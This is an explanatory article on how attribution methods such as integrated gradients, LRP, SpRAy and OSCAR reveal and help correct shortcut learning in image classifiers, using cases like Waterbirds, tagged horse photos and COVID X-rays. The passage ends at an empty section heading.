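# Using attribution maps to find and correct shortcuts in neural networks

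## What a shortcut is and what an attribution map shows

An attribution map scores each element of a model's input (a pixel, a region of an image, a word) by how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. Researchers use these maps to look for shortcuts, where a neural network gets the right answer by relying on something that merely accompanies that answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that alone because pneumonia is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others. An attribution map can expose this shortcut by showing a high score on the token. Researchers can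 then use the scores in a training penalty that discourages the model from relying on the token.

### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and groups

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but is not part of the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to any feature outside the set relevant to solving the task as intended, even if the correlation is perfect. Relevance therefore depends on what people want the model to do. The scenery behind a bird is irrelevant to a classifier of bird types but highly relevant to a classifier of habitats. Some spurious correlations exist in the world (ducks do spend more time near water), and others come from how people gathered the data, as when one photographer signs all the pictures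 of a single class.

A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a trained model relies on. A dataset may contain many spurious correlations that a given model ignores, so whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. A model that relies on a shortcut is often called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading the questioner's face.

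The usual test case is Waterbirds, an image set built to contain a spurious correlation of known strength. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of labelled photographs and pasting each onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land.

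A group is the set of examples that share a class and a value of the shortcut feature. Here that feature is the background, so the images fall into four groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because otherwise the rare groups would have had too few images for a reliable measurement.

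### Why test accuracy hides a shortcut

People usually test a model on a random part of the data they collected, which has the same spurious correlations as the rest. A model that relies on backgrounds can therefore do as well on the test as one that relies on the birds themselves. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images of the same sort very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer followed the pattern. Shape and position both predicted the label in the training images, so the network could not have learned from them that shape was the intended rule.

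The arithmetic is simple. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the test data, $\text{acc}_g$ the accuracy on that group, and $m$ the number of groups. Then

$$\text{ordinary accuracy}=\sum_g p_g\,\text{acc}_g,\qquad \text{average group accuracy}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_g \text{acc}_g,\qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g \text{acc}_g .$$

Ordinary accuracy weights each group by its size, so the groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer count for little because they are small. Average group accuracy weights every group equally, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

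The difference is large on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way and measured 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. They weighted the average by each group's share of the training set, so it is roughly the accuracy they would have measured on a randomly held-out test set. The 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images, so a model could get four in ten of such birds wrong and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy.

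They also stopped training after a single pass through the data, which gave 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on the worst group. The two networks' average accuracies differ by 3.5 points, which doesn't reveal that one of them fails almost completely on a whole group. Training accuracy doesn't reveal such failures either, because the fully trained network fitted every group in the training set perfectly, including the rare ones.

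*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports a starker case. Each synthetic image shows a small red square, and the label depends on how bright the square is. In 98% of the images in each class, the brightness of the background also reveals the label. A network trained on 800 of these images reached 97.5% accuracy on validation data with the same skew, but its average group accuracy on that data was 49.7%. On a balanced test set it scored 51.1% overall and 1.8% on the worst group, about what one would expect from a model that uses only the background.

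Group accuracies also have limitations. Someone must already suspect the shortcut and label its value on each test example. Accuracies for small groups are noisy (each rare group in that validation set held two images), and examples within a group can vary. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and the performance of one training method, which had been slightly ahead on the original images, dropped by about 34.7%. The paper proposes a competing method, so the comparison is not impartial, but a high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee similar accuracy on a different mix of birds within the same group.

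### How attribution methods compute their scores

Researchers can use attribution maps to look for a shortcut before anyone has labelled it. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for the class of interest and $x_i$ is one element of the input $x$, such as a pixel value. Most disagreements between attribution methods arise because the methods measure slightly different properties of $f$.

**Input gradient.** The simplest attribution is the derivative of the score with respect to each input element:

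$$g_i(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using the gradient by analogy with a linear model, where the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. They took the gradient's absolute value at each pixel, using the largest value across the three channels for colour images. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. For $f$ they used the raw class score rather than the probability computed from it, because the probability of "waterbird" can also rise when the score for "landbird" drops.

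The gradient measures how the score would change if a pixel changed a little, which can differ a great deal from how much the pixel contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. If a watermark is bold enough to push a network's score into a flat region like this, it could decide the prediction and still not appear on a gradient map.

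**Gradient times input.** Multiplying the gradient by the input value gives

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up exactly to the score, so each one is a share of the prediction. In a deep network they generally do not, and the plateau problem remains because any value multiplied by a zero gradient is zero. The multiplication also gives every element whose value is zero an attribution of zero, whatever the model does with it. If black pixels have the value zero, a black marker on an X-ray disappears from the map.

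**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to deal with the plateau by collecting gradients along a whole path. Choose a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, often a black image, and move in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. Attributions always sum to the change in output, $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

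The weak point of integrated gradients is the baseline, because any pixel that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, the black marker therefore gets zero attribution here too. Completeness also doesn't fully determine how credit is divided among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients credit the whole output to $x_1$, while another method that also satisfies completeness splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

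**Grad-CAM.** This method (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on a late convolutional layer of an image network instead of on the pixels. Such a layer consists of channels, each of them a coarse grid of activations $A^k_{uv}$ that responds to some pattern at position $(u,v)$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over the $Z$ positions of each channel to get a weight for that channel, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps the positive part:

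$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad L_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big).$$

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The maps are smooth and easy to read, partly because they are coarse. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has a 7 by 7 grid for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so a small tag next to an animal's leg may share a cell with the leg. The method discards negative values, which removes evidence against the class. It also averages over positions, which can cancel out a channel that raises the class score in one place and lowers it in another.

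**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** LRP starts from the output score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule as

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j ,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ has received from above and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, typically its activation times the connecting weight. If a neuron holds 6 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Nothing gets lost on the way, which gives the conservation rule

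$$\sum_i R_i=f(x).$$

Conservation helps find shortcuts because relevance can be summed over regions. For example, adding up the relevance scores on the background of a Waterbirds image gives the portion of the "waterbird" output that came from the background.

Conserving relevance does not guarantee that an LRP map is informative. LRP is a family of rules, and one of them, the flat rule, divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, regardless of the weights. This rule conserves relevance perfectly, but on its own it would carry hardly any information about the model. Practitioners use it only in the lowest layers. Other variants keep only the positive contributions, so the map omits the evidence against a class. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection: two networks that give identical outputs for every input can receive different LRP maps, because LRP depends on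 how the network is wired as well as on the function it computes. Gradients and integrated gradients do not have this defect.

**Occlusion.** Here one covers a patch $P$ of the image, for instance with grey, runs the model again and records the drop in the score:

$$O_P=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }P\text{ covered}).$$

Sliding the patch over the image produces a map and requires one run of the model per position. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used this technique to find which parts of a scene affected a classifier's output. It is the most direct of these methods because it changes the input and measures the effect on the output.

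Occlusion misses redundant features. Suppose that $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)$ and that a shortcut $x_1$ and a real feature $x_2$ are both present with value 1. Covering either one leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero. The gradient is also zero, whereas integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each feature one half. Occlusion can also make an unimportant region look important. If a grey square covers the middle of a forest, the output may fall simply because the training data contained nothing like the altered image, a problem Sundararajan and colleagues note for altered images in general.

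LIME and SHAP are two other common methods. LIME hides random subsets of an input's regions or words, records the model's outputs, and fits a small linear model to them. The linear model's coefficients serve as the map. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the output when a feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. SHAP has to approximate this average because $n$ features can be added in $n!$ orders.

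All of these maps assign scores to locations in the input, but some shortcuts don't have a separate location. For example, a colour cast that distinguishes one hospital's microscope slides from another's covers the same pixels as the tissue. In such cases, researchers use concept activation vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that represent a concept.

### A worked example with two features

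A model with two inputs is small enough to solve by hand. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The real feature is $x_1=y+\text{noise}$ with noise of variance 1, and the shortcut is $x_2=y+\text{noise}$ with noise of variance 0.25, the two noises being independent. In the collected data the shortcut is therefore the cleaner signal. Fit a linear score $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ by least squares, that is, choose the weights that minimise the average of $(y-f(x))^2$. Since $E[x_1^2]=2$, $E[x_2^2]=1.25$ and $E[x_1x_2]=E[x_1y]=E[x_2y]=1$, the weights must satisfy

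$$2w_1+w_2=1,\qquad w_1+1.25\,w_2=1,$$

and the solution is $w_1=1/6$ and $w_2=2/3$. The shortcut gets four times the weight of the real feature because its noise has a quarter of the variance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the same explanation for much larger models, which tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

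At the point $x=(1,1)$ the score is $5/6$. Gradient times input assigns $1/6$ to the real feature and $2/3$ to the shortcut, so the shortcut accounts for 80% of the score. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline and occlusion with zeros give the same numbers because the model is linear.

If the shortcut reverses, so that $x_2=-y+\text{noise}$, as might happen at a new hospital, the mean score for examples with $y=+1$ becomes $1/6-2/3=-0.5$, which has the wrong sign. If the noise is Gaussian, the sign of the score is right 98.7% of the time on the original data and 9.0% of the time after the reversal. A model that used $x_1$ alone would be right 84.1% of the time in both situations. Giving up the shortcut lowers accuracy by more than 14 points on test data like the original, so anyone who selects models by that accuracy would keep the shortcut.

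A single map can also understate how much a model relies on a shortcut. At $x=(2,\,0.25)$ the shortcut accounts for only a third of the score, although the weights are the same as before. Delzer and Bender similarly warn that the map for one image may look valid because that image happens not to contain the confounding feature. In the collected data $x_2$ is the better predictor, so the 80% is not in itself a fault. Only someone who knows the task can say that the model should not use $x_2$.

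The weights of a real network can't be inspected in this way, and the work follows a fixed order. The first step is to look through many maps for scores on things that should not matter. The second is to confirm the suspected shortcut by changing the input, because a strange map may come from a fault in the attribution method as easily as from one in the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, cut a source tag out of horse photographs and pasted it onto a picture of a car. The third step is to correct the model through the data, the training loss or the model's internal activations. The last is to test the corrected model on group accuracies or on a shifted test set, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. A cleaner map cannot replace that test, since training against a map may change the map without changing the model's reliance on the shortcut.

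## Finding shortcuts with attribution maps

People usually start looking for shortcuts by inspecting attribution maps for single predictions, because this takes only the model, some images and an attribution method. This is slow, and people tend to notice what they already half expect. Searching the maps of a whole dataset takes more preparation, but it has revealed shortcuts that nobody had thought of.

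### Inspecting single predictions

The images to inspect should include correct, confident predictions, because a shortcut mostly leads to right answers on data like the training set. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model that summarises local edge patterns and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a convolutional network that had already been trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Their average precision on horses, a measure of how well a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was almost equal, at 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. But on a horse picture with a source tag in the corner, the Fisher vector classifier's map had its highest scores on the tag,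 while the network's map had them on the horse and rider.

The sample should cover every class and every data source, plus a few objects outside their usual setting. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector classifier, which had learned to detect boats by the water around them, predicted "aeroplane", but in the network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat. Averaging all the maps of a class takes little extra work and reveals shortcuts that always appear in the same place. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier's average map was strongest along the bottom and in the bottom left corner, where the tag usually was, while the network's was strongest around the centre.

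Attribution maps normally explain the raw score of the predicted class. When the prediction is wrong, a second map for the correct class is also useful, because something in the image may have lowered that class's score. In the Fisher vector classifier's maps for "boat", water had positive scores, and the boats and people that hid the water had negative ones. An attribution method that discards negative values would have shown the reliance on water but not the penalty on boats.

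Comparing many images or several models takes a number. If someone has drawn a box around the object, the simplest number is the share of positive attribution that falls outside it. This share depends heavily on how much of the picture the object fills, so Lapuschkin and colleagues compared averages per pixel instead:

$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q\in P_{\text{out}}}R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p\in P_{\text{in}}}R_p},$$

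where $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the pixels with positive relevance inside and outside the box. The network had a lower ratio than the Fisher vector classifier for most classes. Its highest values were for chairs, dining tables, sofas and other indoor items, which often share a photograph, so the relevance outside one item's box may well lie on another piece of furniture.

An average can hide a small shortcut. In a map of 100 cells, all with positive scores, the object might cover 20 cells with a total score of 6, while the background has a total of 4. The background then holds 40% of the total score, and the ratio of its average score to the object's is $(4/80)/(6/20)\approx 0.17$, which looks harmless. But if 3.2 of the 4 background units lie on one cell with a watermark, that cell scores more than ten times as much as the average object cell, and the ratio is still 0.17.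 It therefore helps to record where the highest score lies as well. The pointing game does this by measuring the fraction of images whose highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reviews this measure among others, and also describes averaging the attribution inside a mask of any chosen item, which suits a region that someone already suspects, such as the tag.

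Researchers devised the pointing game to evaluate attribution methods, assuming that a well-trained model relies on the object. Someone looking for a shortcut instead assumes that the map is accurate and uses it to test the model. A low score could mean that the model relies on something other than the object or that the map is wrong.

The inspector needs a domain expert when they can't tell whether a high-scoring region outside the object is relevant to the task. Anyone can see that a watermark isn't part of a horse, but far fewer people can tell whether the outline of the diaphragm is a legitimate sign of a lung disease. It is better to show the expert several maps with the same pattern than a single striking one, and to ask whether the region could inform the diagnosis before mentioning that it might be an artefact.

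### Huskies on snow and X-rays from two sources

In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a faulty classifier to see whether explanations would help people notice the fault. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

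They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a wolf without snow that the model had labelled a husky, and a husky on snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten of the 27 students said they trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions, which highlighted the snow, only three students still trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

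That is a large change, though the conditions were favourable. The shortcut was big and easy to name, and nearly half the students identified it from the two mistakes before they saw any explanation. The same students answered twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the pictures. In some later user studies, maps did not help people find the fault.

*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined shortcuts that arose by accident in the kind of X-ray classifier that many groups published early in the pandemic. Images of infected patients were scarce, so developers often took the positive X-rays from one collection and the negative ones from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the label, including the style of the lettering, the cropping and the way patients stood.

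DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on data of this kind. The networks were almost perfect on held-out X-rays from the sources they had trained on and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Attribution maps had high scores in parts of the lungs, but also on the letters that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side, and at the edges of the image. As further evidence, the researchers trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and the altered images differed from the originals in these markings too.

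The drop at outside hospitals showed that there was a problem, and the maps suggested its cause. DeGrave and colleagues also warn against relying on the outside test alone. If the new data come from two collections that differ in a similar way, a model can keep its accuracy there while still using the shortcut.

### Clustering the maps of a whole dataset

An inspector might look at only fifty to a few hundred maps. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced alongside the horse example, sorts all the maps of a class into clusters so that the inspector can look at a few typical cases from each. The procedure has six steps.

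1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 by 20 grid. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave qualitatively the same results.
3. Build a similarity graph. Treat each shrunken map as a list of 400 numbers and find its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k=\log n$ for $n$ maps. Set $w_{ij}=1$ if either of the maps $i$ and $j$ is among the other's nearest neighbours, and $w_{ij}=0$ otherwise.
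4. Count the links of each map, $d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}$, put the counts on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and form the graph Laplacian $L=D-W$. Compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
5. Sort the eigenvalues from small to large and look for a sudden jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of clusters. Use each map's entries in the corresponding eigenvectors as its coordinates, and group the maps with an ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means.
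6. Look at the maps and images in each cluster and decide whether the shared pattern belongs to the task.

The eigenvalues count clusters because of the identity

$$v^{\top}Lv=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is zero only if $v$ has the same value on every pair of linked maps. Each group of maps with no links to the rest therefore contributes one eigenvalue of exactly zero, with an eigenvector that is constant on that group and zero elsewhere. Suppose there are four maps, with links between maps 1 and 2 and between maps 3 and 4. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two clusters. Real groups usually have a few stray links between them. Adding a weak link of weight 0.1 between maps 2 and 3 changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one eigenvalue is now exactly zero, but the jump from the second to the third still indicates two clusters.

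Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, whose eigenvalues can be compared between classes with different numbers of images. They could therefore rank all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by the second-smallest eigenvalue and start with the classes whose maps fell most clearly into separate groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" came first and "boat" second, with a noticeable gap before "car".

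The horse maps formed four clusters. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and similar equipment. In the other two, it lay on the source tag, with one cluster for upright photographs and one for wide ones. These two were probably separate because the tag ended up in different grid positions once the maps had the same shape. Clustering the photographs themselves gave one connected mass, as did clustering the network's maps. Because the tag covers few pixels, photographs that share it may not look alike, but their maps do if the model relies on it.

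About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, and all of them came from one online repository of horse photographs. The benchmark had been in use for almost a decade without anyone reporting the tag. To confirm the finding, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier then failed to recognise the horse, and the relevance in that corner disappeared while the rest of the map stayed the same. The network's prediction and map hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". This classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged test pictures than in untagged ones, while the network showed little difference.

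Such accuracy comparisons need to be read alongside the maps, because a model can do better on pictures containing an object without relying on that object. Both models recognised horses better in pictures with a hurdle, but according to the maps, only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. The network's relevance lay on the horses and the riders' knees. Photographers tend to take jumping horses from the front, and that pose probably made them easier for the network to recognise.

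SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network's input had to be square, so the developers had scaled each photograph down and filled the empty strips by repeating the border pixels. For a plane in the sky, this produces smooth blue bands. A small cluster of aeroplane maps had its relevance on those bands at the top and bottom. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The network's average outside-to-inside ratio for aeroplanes was also low, so it did not reveal the shortcut either.

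They tested the suspicion by filling the strips in other ways. Mirroring the picture, cropping it, and padding with a random colour or random noise all lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane pictures, and noise lowered it most. Sky-blue padding lowered the score less than cropping or random colours did. On pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the "aeroplane" score, and the effect was larger for strips at the top and bottom (about 3,800 wide pictures) than at the sides (about 900 upright ones). The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by their shape, but it could wrongly report one when a camera was pointed at an empty sky.

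SpRAy requires no masks or labels for the shortcut, but a person has to interpret the clusters, because some may only reflect different kinds of picture within a class. The method compares maps cell by cell, so it works best when the shortcut appears in the same place in each image. If a tag could appear anywhere, its maps would be scattered over many small clusters or form none. In their 2026 replication, Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels from SpRAy on several datasets.

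### Scoring every image against a box

If a dataset already has boxes around its objects, a program can score every image and pick out the suspicious ones. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, do this for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as a list of tokens. In the model they used, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. Their method drops one token at a time and records the change in the model's confidence in the true class:

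$$z_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}.$$

Vision transformers accept token lists of any length, so a patch can be occluded by removing its token instead of covering it with a grey square. A convolutional network still has to receive some value for each covered pixel. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a partly masked panda as a soccer ball, while a vision transformer with the masked tokens removed still recognised the panda.

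The scores then give two indices. The average index is the mean influence of the tokens outside the box divided by the mean influence of those inside. The maximum index does the same with the largest values:

$$\text{A-TSI}=\frac{\text{mean}\{z_i: i \text{ outside}\}}{\text{mean}\{z_i: i\text{ inside}\}},\qquad \text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max\{z_i: i\text{ outside}\}}{\max\{z_i: i\text{ inside}\}} .$$

A value above 1 means that the tokens outside the box matter more than those inside. The average index can stay low while the maximum is high, as in the watermark example above. Kang and colleagues recommend using the maximum. Like occlusion, the method misses redundant features. It should therefore be better at catching small watermarks than wide backgrounds, where neighbouring patches carry the same information.

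*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* compares three transformers on the ImageNet validation set, about 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, excluding 11,221 in which the box filled nearly the whole image. The three models have the same architecture but were trained differently. One was trained on class labels, while the other two, DINO and MAE, first learned from images without labels. On pictures that all three classified correctly, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for the label-trained model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. So the training method can greatly change which parts of an image a model relies on, even when the architecture stays the same.

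Kang and colleagues' averages only partly support their further conclusion that correctly classified pictures contain fewer spurious features. For the label-trained model, the maximum index was 0.64 on pictures that all three models classified correctly and 0.94 on those that at least one got wrong, but the difference comes from small objects. For objects covering 121 to 160 tokens, the pattern reversed, with 0.51 on the correct pictures and 0.39 on the others. The average index was also slightly higher on the correct pictures, at 0.54 against 0.51. MAE showed the same reversals, whereas DINO had higher values on the misclassified pictures throughout. Mistakes made with low confidence are a promising place to look for shortcuts, since the label-trained model's maximum index averaged 1.13 when its confidence was below 25% and between 0.77 and 0.87 otherwise.

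Among correctly classified pictures, the classes with the highest maximum index for the label-trained model were space bar (4.99), puck (3.84) and ping-pong ball (3.35). Kang and colleagues examined several hundred high-scoring pictures and found that only some of the reasons for the high scores were shortcuts in the model. Some pictures had influential watermarks, and in the sports pictures the models often relied on the players. But a ping-pong ball may fill a single token, so most of the usable evidence must be outside it. Some boxes were wrong or inconsistent. For rapeseed, one annotator had boxed a few plants and another the whole field. The pictures labelled "space bar" were also nearly identical to those labelled "typewriter keyboard".

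A high index thus flags an image for a person to inspect. The method needs a box around the object in every image, or a mask that follows its shape. Using masks instead of boxes seldom changed an index by more than 0.05, so boxes are usually good enough. Kang and colleagues also applied the method to mammograms, where some high-scoring images had influential tokens in fat tissue outside the breast, but they give only examples. They acknowledge that they have not checked the indices against known shortcuts, so nobody yet knows how often a high index is a false alarm.

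### Shortcuts that people cannot see

Inspection, clustering and boxes all depend on a person recognising the shortcut once it is highlighted, and sometimes nobody can. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't point to the features that reveal it. If sex and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, a diagnostic model may use those features, and its maps would highlight areas of the brain without showing that the model is using them to detect sex.

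*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the model's maps with those of a model that predicts the suspected attribute. Its method, OSCAR, uses three models. The test model is the one suspected of using a shortcut. The attribute model predicts the attribute, such as sex. The baseline model does the same task as the test model but was trained on data in which the attribute and the label are roughly independent.

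OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, using a grid, automatically drawn patches or an anatomical atlas. For each model and image, it averages the attribution in each region and ranks the regions from most to least important. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one profile per model: $R^{T}$ for the test model, $R^{A}$ for the attribute model and $R^{B}$ for the baseline. Ranking removes differences in scale between the models' maps, and taking the median reduces the noise from single images.

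Similar profiles for the test and attribute models would not prove much, since all three models may give high ranks to the middle of the picture. OSCAR therefore removes what the baseline profile can explain. It fits a straight line that predicts $R^{T}$ from $R^{B}$ and another that predicts $R^{A}$ from $R^{B}$, keeps the residuals $e^{T}$ and $e^{A}$, and correlates them. The result is the partial correlation, which one can also write in terms of the three ordinary correlations between the profiles:

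$$\rho_{TA\cdot B}=\text{corr}(e^{T},e^{A})=\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}} .$$

If, say, $r_{TA}=0.6$, $r_{TB}=0.7$ and $r_{AB}=0.6$, the partial correlation is only 0.32, so much of the apparent agreement was common to all three models.

A permutation test then estimates how easily such a correlation could arise by chance. It shuffles the region labels 10,000 times, recomputes the correlation each time, and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as extreme as the real one. The test assumes that the regions are interchangeable, which is not quite true. The Grad-CAM maps that Achara and colleagues mainly used start from a coarse grid, so neighbouring regions have similar scores. This makes the number of independent comparisons smaller than the number of regions, so the p-values are probably too low. The researchers also resampled the test images 10,000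 times to get confidence intervals. When they repeated the training with different random seeds, the partial correlation stayed largely stable.

They tested OSCAR on shortcuts they had created themselves. They trained a hair-colour classifier on 10,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA: 4,975 of blond women, 4,975 of non-blond men and only 25 each of blond men and non-blond women. They also built a similar set of chest X-rays from CheXpert, linking sex to fluid around the lungs, and a set of brain scans linking sex to Alzheimer's disease. With a ResNet-50, the partial correlation was 0.96 to 0.97 on the portraits, 0.90 to 0.92 on the X-rays and 0.89 on the brain scans. With another network, InceptionV3, it was 0.85 to 0.86 on the portraits and 0.76 to 0.80 on the X-rays.

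To check that OSCAR does not give high values for every model, Achara and colleagues weakened the shortcut step by step, raising the number of images in each rare group from 25 to 2,000. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, towards zero on the X-rays and below zero on the portraits. The ordinary correlation between the test and attribute models changed much less.

They also compared OSCAR with a common alternative, training a small classifier to predict the attribute from the model's internal features. For the ResNet-50 on portraits, this probe separated men from women with an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random man and a random woman in the right order) of 0.982 under the strongest shortcut and 0.972 for the balanced baseline. Gender was almost equally easy to predict from both models' features, although only one model relied on it heavily, so a probe's success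 is little evidence that a model uses the information it contains.

To locate the shortcut, OSCAR standardises the residuals and multiplies them region by region. The products sum to the partial correlation, up to a constant factor, so a region with a large positive product contributes a lot to it. On the portraits, these regions were mainly in the lower face. On the X-rays, they were spread widely, perhaps because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image.

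To check that the regions matter, Achara and colleagues used them to reweight the test model's last feature maps without retraining it. They gave less weight to regions tied to the attribute and more to regions tied to the task. They chose the strength of the weighting on three quarters of the balanced test set and measured accuracy on the remaining quarter, rotating which quarter was held out. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the same weights moved to the wrong places.

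| Model and data | Worst-group accuracy, unchanged | With OSCAR's regions | With displaced regions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, portraits | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, portraits | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

On the portraits, the regions are clearly related to the errors, at least for the ResNet-50. On the X-rays, reducing the influence of the regions brings little or no gain. This fits a shortcut that is spread over the same area as the evidence of disease, so that reducing a region's influence removes both.

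OSCAR needs no masks, and nobody has to recognise the shortcut by eye. However, users must name the attribute in advance and have labels for it, as well as enough examples of the rare groups to train a baseline. The brain scan data had too few of these examples to balance the baseline's training set fully. The images must also be aligned so that a given region always shows the same part of the face or body. This rules out most collections of everyday photographs, including the horse pictures.

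### Models trained without labels

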